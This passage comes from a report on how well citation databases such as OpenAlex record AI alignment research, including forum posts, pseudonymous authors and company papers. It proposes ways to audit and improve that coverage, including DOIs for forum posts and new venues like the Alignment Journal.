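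Suppose a researcher has 60 citations to forum posts under a pen name and 90 to papers under a legal name. A database that covers both would list two people, with 60 and 90 citations, instead of one with 150. This would make impact look more evenly spread than it is. Merging the two names would fix the count, but it could identify a researcher who wanted to stay anonymous.

Fellowships create a different problem, because several organisations can claim the same work. MATS has had 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors, some of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If a doctoral student writes a paper at MATS with a mentor from Anthropic, the student's university, MATS and Anthropic could each reasonably claim it. MATS collects its papers in its own Google Scholar profile, but a database that relies on affiliations won't credit the paper to MATS if the student lists only the university.

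The comparison also depends on how a study treats people who change jobs. Suppose someone's university papers get 300 citations, and a paper they write after joining an AI company gets 100. A study that uses the affiliation printed on each paper credits the university with 300 and the company with 100, while one that sorts people by their current employer credits the company with all 400.

This could affect many of the field's best-connected researchers. In the co-authorship study, fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the 200 papers. But they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors, ranked by how often they linked others in the network. Most had changed jobs in mid-career rather than gone from study to a first job. Gnewuch and colleagues cite research finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

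Some company work names no individual authors. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a paper on a famous geometry problem that lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had argued that the whole company had achieved the result and that it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Fortnow agrees in this case.

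If companies signed alignment papers with only the company's name, a ranking of organisations would work normally, but a ranking of people would be inaccurate. If a paper had 5,000 citations, all of them would go to an "author" called OpenAI or, if the person compiling the ranking removed that entry, to nobody. Removing the entry would make company researchers look less influential and could make independents look more influential.

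### Who gets the citation when an idea spreads?

It might not matter much that databases miss an independent researcher's posts if the important ideas later appear in papers the databases cover. The logit lens partly supports this view, since the idea itself appears in the tuned lens paper.

When a blog post is developed into a paper, the citations can go to whoever wrote the paper. Neel Nanda kept the credit for his grokking research because he was an author of both the post and the later paper. A forum author who isn't involved in the paper gets only the citations to the post, which many databases don't count. The known cases are also a biased sample, because ideas that nobody turned into papers are hard to find, and some of them may have been important.

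Researchers in other fields have studied how often people use an idea without citing its source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, used software to find phrases that physicists associate with a particular discovery, such as "quantum discord". They then looked for papers that used the phrase without citing any of the papers that introduced the idea.

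The researchers found 343 physics topics with such "hidden citations". On average, the original papers had 98 hidden citations for every 100 ordinary ones. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, although the researchers warn that figures for individual papers are provisional. The more often papers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source.

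Much of the credit went to reviews, books and later applications. In about 60% of cases, a paper with a hidden citation cited another work that cited the original. If the same pattern held for an alignment idea with 100 ordinary citations, another 98 papers would use the idea without citing its source. About 59 of those would cite a later work that cited the source, and about 39 would not.

Meng and colleagues found no significant bias by gender, country or institutional prestige beyond the biases already present in ordinary citations. This is some evidence that authors outside elite institutions don't lose more credit in this way. However, the original papers in the study averaged 434 citations, compared with 1.4 for all the physics papers, so their authors were already well recognised. The method also identified the originals from database records, so it couldn't have included a forum post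 that had no record.

There appears to be no similar study of alignment research. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) discusses experiments in which several experts independently choose the references for the same text. An alignment version could offer experts both forum posts and equally relevant papers, and test whether they choose the posts less often.

Academics can lose credit to forum authors too. In *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented*, users discuss the complaint that the site's writers "reinvent" ideas that academics already had. One user had heard that a body of work on probability and finance contained many ideas that LessWrong readers would associate with logical induction, a theory from MIRI about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. This is weak evidence of lost credit, because it is hearsay about one case and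 because someone who reinvents an idea without having seen the original hasn't used it.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* raises the same concern about safety and ethics researchers, who may rediscover each other's concepts without citing them. About 60% of the safety papers it covers never refer to AI ethics, and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety. These figures make it plausible that each field fails to credit the other, but most of the papers may have had no reason to mention the other field.

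Missing citations between papers and forum posts currently make little difference to anyone's total in OpenAlex. If a post without an OpenAlex record uses an academic's idea without citing it, the academic's total is unaffected because OpenAlex would not have counted the citation. If a paper uses an idea from such a post without citing it, the forum author's total is also unaffected because OpenAlex has no record of the post to which it could add the citation. Missing citations would matter more if OpenAlex indexed the posts, because they would then lower the totals of both academics and forum authors.

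## How can coverage be measured and repaired?

Anyone with a few weeks could measure how well a citation database covers alignment research. They would need a definition of the field, a list of publications that doesn't come from the database, and a lot of searching.

### Auditing a database

The auditor should first write down what counts as alignment research, since a change of definition moved the Alignment Forum's share of the field from 75% to 29%. Riedel and Deibel's rule is a good starting point. It requires a work to address the problem in substance and to be intended for other researchers. Two people can apply the rule separately to the same 50 works and rewrite it if they often disagree.

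The next step is to list eligible works from the places where researchers publish, including forum archives, conference proceedings, arXiv, company websites, and the publication pages of nonprofits and training programmes. The list should not come from a database or from bibliographies. A post that also exists as an arXiv paper should appear once, with both locations noted.

The auditor then draws a separate random sample from each kind of venue, because a single sample from the whole list might contain only a handful of company web pages. The auditor has to weight the results by the size of each group, as in this invented example.

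| Venue | Works in the field | Works sampled | Sampled works with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | 1,000 | 100 | 95 |
| arXiv only | 1,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Forums | 3,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Company websites | 200 | 100 | 20 |

The database has records for 210 of the 400 sampled works, or 52.5%. Forum posts are only a quarter of the sample but 58% of the field. Applying each venue's rate to all its works gives 950 + 900 + 150 + 40 = 2,040 works out of 5,200, so the estimated coverage rate for the field is about 39%. With 100 works sampled per venue, the margin of error for each venue is at most about 10 percentage points.

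For each work, the auditor searches by DOI or arXiv number, then by title, then by author and any earlier title. The auditor should note whether the database has no record, one record or several, and whether the date, affiliations and reference list are right. At ten minutes per work, checking 400 works in one database takes about 67 hours.

The date of the search matters too. Haupka found that OpenAlex had 7.1 million records from repositories in September 2025 and 45.4 million in February 2026, counting only works published from 2018 to 2024. An audit from that September would be a poor guide to data downloaded five months later.

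A database can have a record of a work and still miss most of its citations, so citations need a separate check. The auditor could draw 60 works at random from the same list and write down every reference each one makes to alignment research, including links in the text of forum posts. If each work has 15, that makes 900 citations to look up. These provide much less information than 900 independent observations, because a database that lacks a paper's reference list misses all 15 at once, so the margin of error should be based on the 60 works.

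It is also worth opening some of the papers listed as citing a work to confirm that they do. The auditor should look up the 50 or so most cited works individually, since a random sample could easily miss them.

The results should give separate coverage rates for works and for citations, broken down by venue and by the author's employer at the time of publication. The employer categories should include at least university, AI company, nonprofit and no employer, plus one for pseudonymous authors whose employer is unknown. Dividing everyone into academia and industry would again hide independent researchers.

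### Estimating what two lists both miss

An auditor can sample posts directly from the archives of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, but no archive exists for essays on personal blogs or PDFs on researchers' own websites. Comparing two overlapping lists can give a rough idea of how many of these public works are missing from both, though it can't reveal secret research.

Suppose list A has 200 works, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. Together they contain 290 different works. List B has 30% of the works on list A, so the estimated total is

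200 × 150 / 60 = 500

and 210 works are missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that a work on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B. This is rarely true, because the people who compile such lists read the same newsletters and remember the same famous papers. In the next example, the lists have the same sizes and overlap as before, but the field actually contains 1,000 works.

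| | Works in the field | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Little known | 900 | 120 | 90 | 12 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **200** | **150** | **60** |

Within each row, the lists are independent. For example, list B has 60% of all well-known works and 60% of the well-known works on list A. But well-known works make up 40% of list A and only 10% of the field, so the overlap makes list B look much more complete than it is, and the resulting estimate of 500 is half the true number.

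In general, if work i has a chance pᵢ of being on list A and qᵢ of being on list B, the expected overlap in a field of N works is

N × (mean of p × mean of q + covariance of p and q)

The simple estimate leaves out the covariance, which is positive when the same works tend to be on both lists. Here the means are 0.20 and 0.15, so their product is 0.03. The covariance is also 0.03, which doubles the overlap and halves the estimate.

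An auditor can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each group. In the example, 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 and 120 × 90 / 12 = 900, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. Real works don't divide neatly into two groups, but splitting them by venue and number of citations should help. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this problem. For the combined lists, it runs from roughly 420 to 580, far below the correct total.

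Copying between lists also makes the estimate too low. Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's arXiv papers, so those two collections can't be used as the two lists. Missed matches make the estimate too high. If the auditor misses ten of the shared works because their titles differ between lists, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 600.

### Merging versions, as physicists do

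Donner describes two specialist databases that solved the problem of split preprint citations long ago. SPIRES, which covered particle physics, counted citations both to and from preprints and added a preprint's citations to those of the published version. The Astrophysics Data System (ADS) puts references to the arXiv and journal versions of a paper under one record.

Merging citations to a paper's preprint and published versions can change a study's findings. Donner recalculates a 2020 comparison by Fraser and colleagues, in which papers with a bioRxiv preprint had 45,121 citations in Scopus, 63% more than the 27,658 for a matched group without preprints. Including 2,021 citations to the preprint versions raises the difference to 70%.

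Web of Science and Scopus could do the same for alignment papers, and the main difficulty would be matching the versions accurately. Donner says a working system would need more sophisticated matching rules than his own. The software also has to detect when an article cites both versions, or it will count that article twice.

Merging records risks combining works that are really different. Donner leaves open how many preprints change enough before publication to deserve separate counts. The risk is greater for forum posts, since a five-paragraph idea and the paper that someone else develops from it aren't versions of one work. Asking authors to declare which post a paper replaces would be safer than relying on similar titles, and would also have connected Nanda's grokking post to the paper. But merging doesn't help when a preprint or post never reaches a journal. Donner cites a study that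 could link only about half of preprints to a peer-reviewed version.

### Searching papers for links to posts

The method Fraser and colleagues used to find citations to bioRxiv preprints might also recover citations to forum posts. Scopus had no citable records for the preprints, so they searched its raw reference data for entries with "biorxiv" in the source field. They found 4,826 and matched 4,387 (91%) to particular preprints. Someone with the same access could search for "LessWrong" or "Alignment Forum" instead.

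That search would miss posts that authors link to in a footnote or in the text without a formal reference. Finding those requires the full text of papers, which arXiv offers for bulk download. Forum links are easy to recognise. The address of a LessWrong post contains a 17-character code that is the same on the Alignment Forum, so software can combine links to both copies even if the title has changed.

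A programmer could do this in weeks, and no forum or database would have to change anything. It would give the logit lens post a count based only on papers, excluding links from other posts. However, a link is weaker evidence than a reference, because an author might link to a post only to credit a diagram or define a piece of slang. A study that counts informal links to posts but only formal references to papers would favour forum authors, so it should either apply the same rule to both or report the informal links separately.

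### Giving posts identifiers and reference lists

Haupka's analysis of OpenAlex is a blog post with a DOI from Rogue Scholar, an archive that registers DOIs for science blogs and displays each post with its date and creators. OpenAlex builds many of its records from DOI registrations, so registering a DOI for a post is a much more direct way into the database than converting the post into an arXiv paper. The alignment forums could register DOIs for their own posts, and writers with personal blogs could look into joining Rogue Scholar.

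Giving a post a DOI mostly solves the problem of counting citations to it. Papers that already refer to the post by its title could count too if OpenAlex reran its matching software on their references. To get the post's own citations counted, the forum would also have to supply its references in a form that software can read. The forum could generate a draft list from the links in the post, but the author would have to remove links to event pages and jokes.

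The forum would also have to keep every address working and preserve old versions, because authors revise their posts. The hardest part would be deciding which posts qualify. If every LessWrong post got a record, OpenAlex would gain thousands of short comments on the news and many authors with no citations. Adding those authors would by itself raise the Gini coefficient. Requiring a minimum score from readers' votes would keep most trivial posts out, but then only posts that were popular on the site would be counted.

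Citations from posts are easy to inflate. Suppose an author writes a series of 20 posts and links each one to all the earlier ones. The series has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 citations and gives its author an h-index of 10, even if nobody else has read it. Removing self-citations fixes this case but not one in which three friends cite each other. It would be safer to count citations from posts separately.

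### Publishing bibliographies that software can read

AI companies and nonprofits could publish a file listing all their research, with each work's title, authors, affiliations, date, identifiers and other versions. A file that linked the InstructGPT paper to its earlier title might have kept Strauss and colleagues from losing it. Auditors could also draw samples from these files.

This repair takes the least work. At five minutes an entry, Anthropic could describe the 124 posts on its research page in about ten hours. But a file alone doesn't create database records, so Anthropic should also use a repository such as Zenodo to deposit papers that exist only on its website.

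Organisations would decide what to include, and they would have reason to be generous, especially with joint papers that several of them can claim. The files would not cover work by people without an organisation, so better coverage of companies could reduce independent researchers' measured share. Independent researchers could each maintain a similar list under an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers, but they would have to do it on their own.

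### The Proceedings of ILIAD

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem by creating formal venues for theory that usually appears on forums. ILIAD, an alignment conference with about 120 attendees, first met in Berkeley in August 2024. Its organisers published nine of the workshop papers the following year. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that the process took more than eight months. The organisers had randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise.

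For the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, the organisers aimed for two months and offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's contribution and weaknesses that helps people decide whether to read it. The average cost was about $850 a paper, according to the Alignment Journal, a later project by some of the same people. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the abstracts, but very few did. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' responses.

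The organisers promised that Google Scholar would index every accepted paper. They also let authors publish the same work elsewhere, before or afterwards. That makes it less risky to submit to an unknown venue, but work that already exists as a forum post and an arXiv preprint can end up with a third version, splitting its citations further.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which its founders announced in March 2026, takes the opposite approach. Authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference, partly because the founders want a single version for people to cite. Each article will have a DOI, and the journal will have a registered serial number. Jess Riedel, who built the 2020 database of safety research with Deibel, is one of the two managing editors.

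Anyone can volunteer to review a manuscript listed on the journal's website, and the editors decide whether to accept the offer. Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, but the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. Under one proposed pay scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review submitted a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one submitted two weeks early that included the abstract would earn $1,500.

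The journal's founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, and donors are paying for its first year. At that price, reviewing the 2,138 forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues counted would cost about $6.4 million, so the journal can cover only a selection.

The Alignment Journal's editors want results that would still matter if the model, dataset or benchmark were forgotten, such as theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments. This fits the theoretical work that databases miss most. But the editors also plan to reject, without review, interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model and make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The logit lens post might well have been rejected on those grounds. The journal also excludes benchmarks, most position essays and surveys without deep synthesis.

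Every submission must already be on one of five preprint servers, including arXiv and SSRN. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow, which helps with arXiv's restrictions on position papers. The stated exception doesn't cover an independent researcher who can't find an arXiv endorser, though one of the other servers might take the paper.

*The Alignment Journal* opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026, according to its announcement (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). At that point its website listed four manuscripts under review and no published articles. The four manuscripts needed nine reviewers in total and had three. It is far too early to judge whether the journal will attract the forum's best work or publish it quickly.

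The journal's articles should get OpenAlex records soon after publication because they have DOIs. Web of Science and Scopus will probably take much longer, since both evaluate a journal before including it. The journal won't create records for the older posts that its authors build on. For example, one ODYSSEY paper develops updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in a LessWrong post in 2009. OpenAlex can index the new paper but drop its reference to Dai's post.

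The founders acknowledge that editors might favour people they know when awarding payments. A small field also has few qualified reviewers who haven't worked with the authors. If the journal succeeds, people whose work suits its editors will gain recorded citations, but forum authors who work on other subjects will remain as hard to count as before.

### Filters that remove the new records

Filtering can exclude a work from search results even when its record is perfect. OpenAlex now labels each source with the outside journal lists it appears on, and users can restrict a search to those lists. Jason (2026), in *Trusted journal lists come to OpenAlex*, recommends doing this to avoid predatory journals, and argues that lists of bad journals do the most harm to small and new journals. But a list of approved journals can also hurt a new journal, which won't be on it until someone has assessed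 it.

In *Journal lists in OpenAlex*, Kramer (2026) counts 61 such lists and objects that they mix trustworthiness with prestige, since many exist for national research evaluations. Filtering by approved journals could severely reduce coverage of alignment research, because it would probably remove forum posts with DOIs, papers that appear only on arXiv and, for now, the Alignment Journal. An auditor should therefore calculate the coverage rate twice, once for the whole database and once with the filter the impact study will use.
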